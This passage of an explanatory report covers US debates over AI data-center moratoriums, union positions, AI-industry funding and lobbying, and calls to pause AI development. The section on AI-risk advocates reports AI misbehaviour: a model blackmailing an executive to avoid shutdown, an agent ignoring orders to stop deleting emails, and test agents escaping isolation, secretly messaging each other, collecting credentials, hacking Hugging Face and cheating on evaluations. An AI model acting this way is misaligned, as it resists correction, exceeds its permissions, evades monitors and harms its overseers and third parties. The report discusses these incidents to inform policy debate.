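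The larger difference is that Sanders's halt would continue if nobody agreed to the terms, while the AFL-CIO's policy lets construction continue as unions press for theirs. A company that ignores the unions' terms faces no automatic penalty. Unlike the bill, the resolution doesn't call for government approval of AI products before release, although delegates did resolve to stop billionaires from "recklessly unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies".

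A measure on data centers probably could not have passed if it had called for a halt. The construction unions, which expect years of work from these sites, belong to the same federation and oppose a moratorium. Their allies outside the trades included Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, who told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly." She added that hospitals and universities, which employ the nurses and professors who had just endorsed the halt, would need the centers.

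Asked about the split in April, Shuler defended the compromise by saying it was a "false choice" to set workers against the environment or the community, since the right policies could benefit both. The AAUP used the same phrase to defend the moratorium, referring to the choice between jobs and democratic control of technology. Both want union jobs under strong rules, but they disagree about whether the rules have to come first.

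Nelson thought the resolution fell short. She told Bloomberg Law that the unions needed to meet and compare how AI was affecting their industries, and that AI was more than something "to react to or have labor provisions for". She wanted unions to work out how to build a human-centered version of AI from the ground up. Her criticism is fair, since the resolution handles AI largely by adding labor terms to it, but she did not say what the alternative would look like in practice.

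The resolution had a more immediate effect on the AFT, which defers to the AFL-CIO and so has no moratorium to support for now. But an AFT resolution does call for enforceable limits on the carbon emissions, water use and energy use of AI data centers. Depending on where regulators set them, these limits could block a good deal of construction even without a moratorium.

### The AFT and the AI companies' money

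Critics attribute the AFT's caution to the money it takes from the industry. In July 2025 the union announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center for teachers, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Futurism called the companies the union's "tech patrons" and described the deal as part of big tech's "ensnaring of a desperate education industry".

OpenAI pledged $10 million of the total over five years, with $8 million in direct funding and the rest in engineering help, computing access and technical guidance. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten nationwide. In return, the companies get access to schools and a chance to win over students, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025).

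Weingarten responds that the union controls the teaching. She said at the launch that staff would learn how to use AI "wisely, safely and ethically", and in May 2026 she told Education Week that the firms had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum.

Even if no company ever influences the syllabus, the companies can benefit without asking for anything, because 400,000 teachers who are comfortable with AI tools are a valuable market. The union is also asking Congress to regulate its own donors, which would be uncomfortable however much they gave.

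The evidence that the money affected the AFT's stand on the moratorium is weak. Spread over five years, $23 million comes to about $2.50 a year for each of the AFT's 1.8 million members. The AFL-CIO holds the same position, and has an obvious reason to because it represents construction workers. The AFT also demanded binding limits on AI companies' energy use and sent its president to appear beside Sanders, which a union trying to please those companies would be unlikely to do. The union's decision not to back a building halt can be explained without the funding, though the funding is a good reason to watch what the AFT does on AI in schools.

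### After the convention

The unions were still split in the autumn. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, described the split on 31 October much as Bloomberg Law had in June, and reported no change of side by any of the unions at the April event. With no national law in sight, the AFL-CIO was by then pressing state legislatures, where it could make gains, for limits on surveillance of workers and on health care decisions made without human oversight.

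The leaders also kept their members' support. Delegates gave Weingarten a tenth term in July. Fain won a second four-year term in October with 68% of the vote, according to Labor Notes' *UAW President Shawn Fain Wins Reelection Victory* (2026), and took the oath that month. AI was only one of many issues for UAW voters, so the result doesn't show whether they support the moratorium. With Fain reelected, though, the union is likely to keep his position on AI.

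Pressure to change sides came mostly from the left. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), published a week after the midterm elections, the organizer Stephen Lerner criticized the June resolution's idea of "responsible data center growth" and some unions' silence. Lerner helped lead Justice for Janitors, which organized more than 100,000 workers in the 1980s and 1990s. He argues that unions grow when they join movements larger than themselves, and that opposition to data centers is now one of the country's largest movements.

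The November ballot results make the second half of that hard to dispute. The first half would be difficult for a federation, because the members who would lose work under a halt are not the ones who would gain from a more popular labor movement. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell University's Buffalo center, gave Bomey a more common explanation for why unions won't all agree: "One loses, the other might gain."

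## Construction unions: build the data centers with union labor

Most workers who would lose jobs under a moratorium are in construction, and their unions want the data centers built. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. The largest of these unions, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), has about 900,000 members.

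In May 2026 the IBEW sent its members a memo asking them to lobby Congress against any bill that would ban data center construction. The union wrote that such bans "would eliminate critical opportunities for union workers", according to Bloomberg Law. It wants labor standards instead. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, lists these as agreements on wages, safety and local hiring, registered apprenticeships, and bidding rules that favor contractors who treat workers well. The IBEW's legislative director says in the union's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) that the data center principles drew more responses from Congress than anything the union had sent before.

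### The boom in union work

*Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that NABTU had a record number of members and apprentices in 2025. Its president, Sean McGarvey, compared the growth to that of the 1950s. He credited data centers, power plants and the Biden administration's factory subsidies, so a moratorium would not threaten all of that growth. But it could also hurt trades that don't work in data centers. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania took no apprentices for four years while nearby power plants shut down. Now that data centers need electricity, it is putting together a class of more than 200.

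In some places the unions depend heavily on this work. Dorsey Hager of the Columbus trades council in Ohio told Levy that data centers took up at least 40% of its members' work hours. Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26, in the Washington area, put his local's share at 50% or more. Both figures are estimates by officials who want the building to continue. In Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), an apprentice in Columbus put the share at 60% for her IBEW local. The two Columbus figures are compatible because data centers need an unusual amount of wiring, which gives electricians a larger share of the work. The IBEW says 45 to 70% of the cost of building a typical data center goes to electrical subcontractors.

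Nationally, data centers account for only 2.3% of construction spending, according to Census Bureau figures that Bloomberg Law reported in June. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) put their share at nearly 30% of all construction by value. If the Census figures are right, that is far too high. The Census figure for data center spending, $50 billion, would be 30% of a total of about $170 billion, and the country spends more than ten times that on construction in a year. A halt would therefore have little effect on construction as a whole, though it would greatly affect a few union locals.

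Nobody has a good count of how much of the work is union. The Associated General Contractors of America, which represents building firms, told Levy that it was probably about a third, based on the union share of commercial construction in general. Google says that most of the labor on its own data centers is union. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association (UA), says his members work on more than 90% of the country's data center projects. That figure comes from an internal survey and would include a site with ten union pipefitters and a thousand nonunion workers, so all three claims could be true.

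### "The data centers would still be getting built"

McManus rejects as unrealistic the complaint that unions are allying themselves with the richest companies in the world. If his union refused to build data centers, he told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built." Nonunion contractors would take the jobs, and the union would lose its best market.

This is a good argument against a boycott by one union, but it does not apply to Sanders's bill, which would stop union and nonunion contractors alike. The trades also commonly warn that the work will move elsewhere. Slaiman argued in the New York Times that if unions say no, the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker. Marzullo, who runs an IBEW local in New York, made a similar point against a state moratorium. Both may well be right about state bans, but under a national ban such as Sanders's, no other state could take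 the work.

McManus made a separate case against a national halt in a letter to Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that has the moratorium bill. McManus (2026) wrote that data centers provide stable jobs for his members and that hospitals, banks and emergency services rely on data centers. The strongest point for his members is that a moratorium would put them out of work. McManus accepted that AI and data centers need "meaningful guardrails" but called a moratorium "knee-jerk".

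### What the unions have signed with AI companies

NABTU and its member unions have made a series of agreements with the companies, and these vary a good deal in how much work they secure:

- **OpenAI, March 2026.** OpenAI will help fund TradesFutures, a nonprofit that prepares people for union apprenticeships. The two sides also agreed to work together on labor standards, policy and "project entitlement", which means getting permission to build. The announcement by NABTU (2026) promises support for union careers but sets no quota of union jobs.
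- **OpenAI and Oracle, April 2026.** This is a labor agreement for one site, the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. All 14 NABTU unions signed it, and NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) expects more than 2,500 construction jobs. Around 700 union workers were on the site by the summer, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).
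- **Microsoft, April 2026.** The deal consists mostly of free courses in how to use AI, with a credential at the end. Microsoft (2026) said that the partnership had already trained 1,500 instructors.
- **Google.** The company's charitable arm is giving $50 million to training in the skilled trades, about $20 million of it for electricians, according to the IBEW.
- **Meta, August 2026.** NABTU's local unions will train people for Meta's sites, and Meta promises a long-term partnership with organized labor. The Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026) gives only broad outlines. Jacobin's writer had earlier accused Meta of trying to avoid union labor on its data centers.

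Only the Michigan agreement clearly commits a company to build with union workers. The others mostly pay for training, which the companies need anyway because they are short of electricians and pipefitters.

The companies also get political help. McGarvey said in Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) that having respected local people speak up for a project "goes a long way". Levy found that at some crowded town meetings, union representatives are the only people who speak in favor.

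### Lobbying in the states

The unions say they want sensible rules rather than bans. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) uses nearly the same words, and LIUNA, the laborers' union, says moratoriums "are not the answer". According to Plautz and Levy, the unions' lobbying in 2026 went further.

Events in Maine fit the unions' account best. The unions supported a bill there to study possible limits on data centers, but withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

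In Colorado, a bill from state senator Cathy Kipp would have imposed clean energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers, but not a ban. She added tax breaks to win over the unions, but they still opposed the bill, and she withdrew it in May. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz. The labor coalition Climate Jobs Colorado argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state in the country to build in and drive projects to Wyoming, where they might burn fossil fuels.

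Unions in Illinois worked against a proposal that data centers supply their own energy. An operating engineers' local there resisted Governor JB Pritzker's plan for a two-year pause in tax incentives for new data centers. Virginia's construction unions defended a sales tax exemption that had helped make the state the world's largest data center market. Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth said she struggled to find Democratic support for her regulations because they were competing with a weaker bill that unions backed.

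The unions do support some regulation. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, worked with union leaders to write new standards that would require prevailing wages, training plans and at least 200 construction jobs per project. At the federal level, NABTU endorsed Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, which would encourage data centers to provide their own power and pay for the extra costs they cause, while meeting labor standards. The bill is similar to the energy rule the unions fought in Illinois, but Van Hollen included them in the drafting and his bill relies on incentives. On this record, the trades will accept rules that come with union jobs and don't slow construction much, but people who want stricter rules can't rely on their support.

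In September several of the unions joined the industry in backing a campaign group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its backers include OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank, the IBEW, the UA and the ironworkers, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*. The group plans to campaign to prevent moratoriums in seven states, starting in places such as Texas and Ohio. In its own Ohio poll, 67% of people had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18% a favorable one. The result reversed when the question included pledges of cheap electricity, jobs and tax revenue. The reworded question is a poor test of opinion, since voters who dislike data centers often do so because they don't believe the pledges.

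### What is left when the building is finished

A data center needs far fewer people to run than to build. McGarvey told Axios that "scores of people, if not hundreds" would maintain and upgrade each one for as long as it ran. If the Michigan campus kept 200 people, that would be 8% of the 2,500 it needs during construction. The AI Now Institute's *Require Job Quality Standards and Local, Targeted Hiring* says data centers "are not significant job creators" and mentions a Colorado proposal that would have given tax and utility benefits to a data center for creating just 25 full-time jobs.

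Jason Shedlock, who leads the Maine trades council, thinks the critics misunderstand his industry. Construction is "a string of temporary jobs", he told Plautz, and he's right that an electrician doesn't expect to stay in a building after wiring it. The number of permanent jobs matters a lot to a town deciding whether to give a company a tax break, but much less to a union, as long as its members have another site to go to.

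But that makes the trades dependent on the boom. In Portside, Stephen Lerner argues that big projects have hurt construction unions before. When the Washington Metro was being built in the 1970s and 1980s, union workers moved to it for the high pay, and nonunion firms took over the smaller jobs they left. He says union membership in construction fell from 80% of workers at the end of the Second World War to 11% now, even as the industry added almost 7 million jobs. One subway project can explain only a little of such a long decline. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a local that gets half its hours from data centers should worry about nonunion firms taking the other work in town.

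Some members already complain about job conditions and lost bargaining power, according to Labor Notes, which interviewed workers from nine union locals that build data centers. An IBEW steward on an Amazon site near Silicon Valley described 58-hour weeks in crowded work areas. The Columbus apprentice said her sites had "almost no journeymen" to train her. If that is common, the boom is helping the trades less than the record apprentice numbers suggest, because apprentices who learn only part of the job will have trouble finding work when the boom ends. Both workers used pseudonyms because their officers don't want public criticism, which makes it hard to know how many others agree.

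### Whether better terms later would make up for a halt

Sanders's bill would give construction workers union contracts on any data center built after the moratorium. Its labor terms include most of what the IBEW asks for and, on paper, much more than the union has now.

As a rough illustration, suppose union members do a third of the work on data centers today and would do all of it under the bill, so that each data center gave them three times as many hours. If construction stopped for two years and then resumed at its old pace, they would make up the lost hours one year after it restarted. If it resumed at only a third of that pace, their yearly hours would be the same as now and they would never make up the loss.

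The real terms would probably be worse. The moratorium has no end date, and the bill's other conditions, including the ban on subsidies, would make data centers harder to build. A project labor agreement does not always mean every worker on the site belongs to a union. The trades are already struggling to find apprentices and could not triple their numbers quickly. Members at a site like the Michigan campus, where the unions already have an agreement, would gain almost nothing.

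Construction workers would also need income during the halt. Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that workers whose union has no jobs for them are "basically on unemployment until their unemployment runs out". The bill provides no pay for them in the meantime, and its ban on upgrades would also put at risk some of the maintenance jobs McGarvey talks about. So the union-labor condition addresses the fear that data centers will be built with cheap nonunion labor, but not the objection that members would lose their jobs first. Paying idled workers would probably win more support from the trades than a promise about later contracts.

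### Bargaining for other workers

Jacobin proposes that construction unions keep building data centers and ask for more in return. It argues that because the public has turned against data centers, the unions are in a good position to make demands of AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's trades council, already gives towns similar advice about school funding and project plans: "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get." Companies do offer money when they have to. Labor Notes reports that a developer in Maryland offered a record $110 million for local schools and amenities to get a 2,100-acre project approved, but local politicians shelved the plan anyway.

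The announcements of the OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta deals don't mention any limits on how employers may use AI on nurses, teachers or office workers. Such limits would be hard to write into a construction agreement, since OpenAI does not run the hospitals that buy its software. It would be easier to include payments, such as a company contribution to a fund for displaced workers for every site the trades build. The unions would need to negotiate any such payments before signing, because project labor agreements usually commit them to avoid work stoppages.

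The plan also depends on the unions having more bargaining power than McManus says. If the data centers would get built without them, the companies have no reason to pay extra for their help. But his union says it works on nine out of ten of these projects, and the companies are spending tens of millions of dollars to train more workers like his members. They also want union members at town meetings. The trades probably do have more leverage than he says, but using it to protect other people's jobs would put some of their own at risk.

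Cooperation has a few small precedents. In Seattle, trades workers helped lay underground pipes that carry waste heat from a data center to a 37-story office tower. MLK Labor's *Resolution on Data Centers and AI*, from the area's union council, cites the project as an example of the ideas contributed by a group of Amazon tech employees, and says that IBEW Local 46 took a resolution backing the approach to the state labor council. The pipes did not protect anyone from displacement, but they gave the trades more work and met an environmental demand. Labor Notes reported that by December a few senior building trades officers elsewhere had also begun to compromise, under pressure from the growing number of local bans.

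## AI-risk advocates: pause because the technology may escape control

While the unions object to how employers use AI, AI-risk advocates are more afraid of the AI itself. They think a capable enough system could escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction. They want to pause the development of more powerful AI, a broader demand than Sanders's data center moratorium.

### How people could lose control

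Two prominent advocates, David Krueger and Max Tegmark, explained the argument to a lay audience at a panel Sanders held in the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Krueger researches AI at the University of Montreal, and Tegmark is an MIT physicist who works on AI. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Programmers wrote the rules for the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Developers train a fairly simple design on enormous amounts of data, and it develops abilities they can't fully explain. Tegmark says of these systems, "we grow them". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or give firm assurances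 that it won't do harm.

This matters more now that companies are building agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step and so need the right aims. Researchers call the problem of giving AI systems those aims "alignment", and Krueger, who has worked on it for years, says nobody knows how to solve it reliably.

Checking an agent's aims is also hard. An agent that a company rewards for each complaint it closes might learn to solve people's problems, or just to get complaints closed. In most cases the two look the same, so a test could easily miss the difference. Krueger had recently asked a workshop of specialists whether they could detect a system that was turning against its makers, and nobody claimed to have solved the problem. Tegmark has given up his research into the inner workings of AI because he thinks companies are much closer to building something uncontrollable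 than to understanding it.

An agent with the wrong aims might also resist correction. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, predicted almost 20 years ago that a smart enough system would avoid being shut down whatever its goal was, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone. Tegmark's evidence was an experiment in which an AI learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found emails about an affair involving the executive responsible for the shutdown, and threatened to expose him. The researchers had invented the company and the affair, so the test shows that a model can come up with blackmail, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

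Krueger described an AI that a researcher at Meta had asked to tidy an inbox. It started deleting all the emails and carried on despite repeated orders to stop. The damage to an inbox is small, but Krueger and Tegmark expect companies to build superintelligence, which Tegmark defines as AI that outperforms humans by huge margins at every job, and they doubt that people could stop it. Krueger compared humanity's position to that of the species people have wiped out by destroying their habitats.

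Few researchers dispute that training is unpredictable or that alignment is unsolved. Researchers disagree mostly about the last two steps, which depend on systems nobody has built yet. Advocates want to stop well before such systems exist because, as an interviewee says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, "we also don't know where the line is".

### Where the advocates differ

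Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, though Fortune reported that he called this "a wild guess". At the panel, Krueger said Hinton's own estimate was closer to 50% and that he lowered it out of respect for other experts. Tegmark put the risk of civilization ending at well above 20% if AI stays unregulated, and Krueger put the risk at more than 50% if governments do nothing.

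These are judgments rather than measurements, and experts' views on the likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the international safety report. But the case for a pause doesn't depend on Krueger's figure. He argued that even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be reason enough to stop, which is hard to dispute if a pause would lower the risk.

They differ more on what to do. Hinton has suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people even once it was stronger than them. Fortune (2026) also quotes him blaming job losses on "the capitalist system" rather than AI. Tegmark would let companies keep building narrow tools, such as AI that looks for cancer cures, but make them meet safety standards before they sell anything, as a sandwich shop has to. Krueger wants AI development to slow down while researchers work on control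 and society works out how people will live if AI can do all the jobs.

Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said that "we are playing with fire". The international safety report he chairs is more cautious. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early could produce bad policy and waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at the other extreme.

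### The "Stop the AI Race" protest

On 21 March 2026, four days before Sanders announced his data center bill, Krueger and Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. Protesters marched from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then to those of xAI, Elon Musk's company. In their invitation, the organizers, Stop The AI Race (2026), made a single demand, that the head of each company publicly promise to pause work on the most advanced AI if every other major lab does the same.

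About 200 people attended the protest, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, which called it the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier ones had drawn about 25. One planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, had attracted hundreds.

The organizers made the demand conditional so that company leaders and employees could accept it. A lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make anyone safer. The head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had tried this approach in September 2025 with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices. Four months later, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined in, and he replied, "I think so."

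A chief executive who expects one rival to refuse can make a promise like that and carry on as before. The promise could still be useful, because if every lab made it, none could go on blaming the others, and a government that wanted to organize a pause would know that the companies had already agreed to one. Trazzi told a local television station that once everyone had agreed, "we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*), but he didn't explain how.

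The organizers complained that in February 2026 Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment to pause. If they are right, Sanders was holding the company to an abandoned promise when he quoted its 2023 pledge in August.

Trazzi brought in 13 groups for a second march in July and added China to the condition. In October, activists held a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

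### How this differs from what labor wants

The protesters' pause, like the one Sanders later proposed, would leave existing models on the market, so it would not save jobs that those models can already do. The unions' rules on AI at work might save those jobs.

These advocates would also end a pause on different terms from Sanders. PauseAI, an activist group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most advanced models until someone has proved them safe, according to Longterm Wiki. An October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban until there was a consensus on safety and the public had accepted it, according to You On AI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Either test would allow a safe model that could do every paralegal's job. By contrast, Sanders's data center bill requires action on job displacement, and its halt would not depend on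 what other countries did.

### Sanders's April panel

Sanders held his panel 13 days after the press conference with the unions. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), and two Chinese researchers took part online. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, and that the Treasury secretary attacked the event.

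In his opening remarks, Sanders discussed jobs, mental health, privacy and elections, then turned to the danger that humanity could lose control of AI, which he thought might be more frightening. He described the industry as "a runaway train with no brakes". He said one might have expected a pause by now, given the scientists' warnings. He called for international cooperation but did not propose a pause.

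Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought countries' efforts so far had been "not very effective" because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves faster than governments do, and the major AI powers don't get along. He suggested that China and the United States look for "safe zones" where they could work together despite their rivalry, starting with safety standards.

Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, agreed that it was dangerous to go on without evidence that superintelligence could be made safe. But he "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger's view of the future. He argued that AI learns its bad behavior from human data, so if people treated other species better, they might be able to teach it to be "super altruistic". That depends on developers being able to choose what an AI learns to value, which is the problem Krueger says nobody has solved.

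Zeng also said that AI with a mathematical guarantee of complete safety might be impossible, citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results rule out a general method for checking the safety of every possible program, but not a proof that one particular system is safe. Nobody has such a proof for a large AI model. If a pause could end only with one, it might last indefinitely, so advocates would have to decide how much risk they could accept.

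### The 2026 incidents

When Sanders announced the superintelligence bill in September, his office wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases of AI "escaping human control" and hacking into other companies' systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts describe quite different events.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the more serious one. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find security flaws, on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. The agents got online anyway. They also found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately, and together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents looked for answers elsewhere instead of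 giving up. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the test required more, and some carried on for days without improving their scores.

Sanders's office called it shocking that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The office could have criticized OpenAI more strongly, because an internal team had noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize what those signs meant. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

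The incident supports parts of the advocates' argument. Nobody had told the agents to organize, and OpenAI thinks they learned to do so from training on other tasks in which agents were allowed to work together. Some set aside their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. This is close to Omohundro's prediction, which covers acquiring resources as well as avoiding shutdown.

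In other respects the incident was far from the disaster Krueger describes. Some agents refused to take part because they thought the hacking was wrong. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model away, and it doesn't describe any attempt by the agents to prevent this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the international safety report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". OpenAI regained control within days of the alarm.

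OpenAI also had better protections that it wasn't using. In later tests, running the models with the setup that ordinary ChatGPT customers get could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A monitoring system that reads the agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These findings are reassuring only if companies keep such systems on and agents keep writing down what they are really doing.

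Anthropic's incidents look more like human error. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor left them online, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own".

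Even so, the models didn't all behave well once they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognized that the targets were real and kept attacking. The second suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided it wasn't. The newest stopped. Anthropic hopes this means newer models are better behaved, but admits that three cases are too few to tell.

Sanders's phrase fits OpenAI's agents reasonably well but is misleading about Anthropic's, which used access that people had left open. McKerchar (2026), a security executive at Sophos, thought both companies' disclosures were about poor containment and that the security basics of the last 30 years still decided the outcome. On that view, the remedy is better security, which doesn't require a pause. An advocate could reply that OpenAI had tested its defenses and the agents still got through.

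### Is the evidence strong enough?

One reply to the advocates is that they have little evidence so far. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight traits that could help an AI escape control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible". More studies found evidence of deception than of any other trait, while the two studies on whether AI can copy itself to other computers had conflicting results. Most of the experiments took place in artificial settings, and none was a good guide to real-world behavior.

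Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, so the modest verdict is unlikely to reflect hostility. But it concerns the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, well before the July incidents, and no responsible researcher would run a fully realistic test of an AI trying to escape.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly finds growing evidence that AI can undermine human control, but concludes that today's models aren't capable enough to cause a full loss of control. Advocates of a pause can accept this because they want to stop development before models become that capable.

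### Is it hype?

Another reply is that extinction talk is advertising. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. This suspicion is common on the left. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and work, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

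The companies have encouraged this suspicion. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then kept building AI. When AI company employees petitioned Washington in July about pacing AI, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that "they could just stop". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also reported the accusation that big companies want rules to keep smaller competitors out.

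Hype is a poor explanation of where the fear came from, though. Omohundro made his prediction long before companies were selling chatbots, and Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was writing about the danger in the early 2000s. Krueger and Tegmark are academics who want the companies stopped.

The companies' conduct in 2026 also doesn't fit the theory well. Anthropic reported break-ins that the two victims it had reached hadn't noticed, but played down its models' skill, explaining that they had used only basic techniques. A company trying to frighten people into admiring its product would have emphasized that skill. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But OpenAI also halted some of its training, and in September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue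 at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This suggests that many of the people giving the warnings believe them, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

Sinofsky's complaint is harder to answer. In the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI later. They did not ask for a pause. According to Fortune (2026), such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. OpenAI's response to the July incident suggests that a lab can slow down alone for a while, despite the competitive pressure the employees described. In late August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold. It released its next model, Astra,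 eight days later.

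## Opponents of a pause: growth, competition with China and the cost of delay

Most members of Congress in both parties rejected a data center moratorium when Sanders proposed one in March, Daly reported, and President Trump has refused to slow AI down. Opponents mostly argue that China would take the lead, or that Americans would lose income and medical progress. Others complain that Sanders has no plan for what comes after a halt.

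The heads of the AI companies are partly on each side. On 12 September Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes their proposal as a coordinated slowdown, so that no company has to stop alone. But that same month OpenAI backed the American Infrastructure Alliance, which campaigns against state moratoriums, so it opposes what Sanders asked for in April. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want every lab to train new models more slowly and still want more computers to serve its customers.

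### The administration's plan

Five days before Sanders announced his bill, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with the stated aim of "global AI dominance". The administration asked Congress to speed up federal permits for data centers and their power plants, and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. It also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all.

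The framework would, however, let states keep their zoning laws, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes, so a town that has blocked a data center through zoning could continue to block it. The administration also agrees with Sanders that new data centers shouldn't raise household electricity bills.

The framework offers workers much less. Congress would use "non-regulatory methods" to add AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programs, and would pay for more research into how AI changes the tasks people do at work. A 50-year-old insurance claims processor who lost her job to automation could take a course in AI, but the framework includes no income or guaranteed work for her if the course doesn't lead to a job.

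### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a data center moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Several Democrats agreed. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote that he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China", and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the moratorium "idiocy", as Reason (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that the bill should be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act".

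Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the argument about competition with China most often. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Trump made a similar argument, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

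Part of this argument is aimed at people who worry about safety. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* held that China would not slow down if America did, and that international rules "tend to follow power, not precede it". On this view, a country that stops building AI gives up its say in how others build it. Responsible Statecraft reported that Bessent attacked Sanders's April panel on the same grounds, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Kimball, of the Washington Policy Center, added a commercial argument that the United States will sell AI technology to Europe and Africa more easily if it has shown at home that its hardware is the best.

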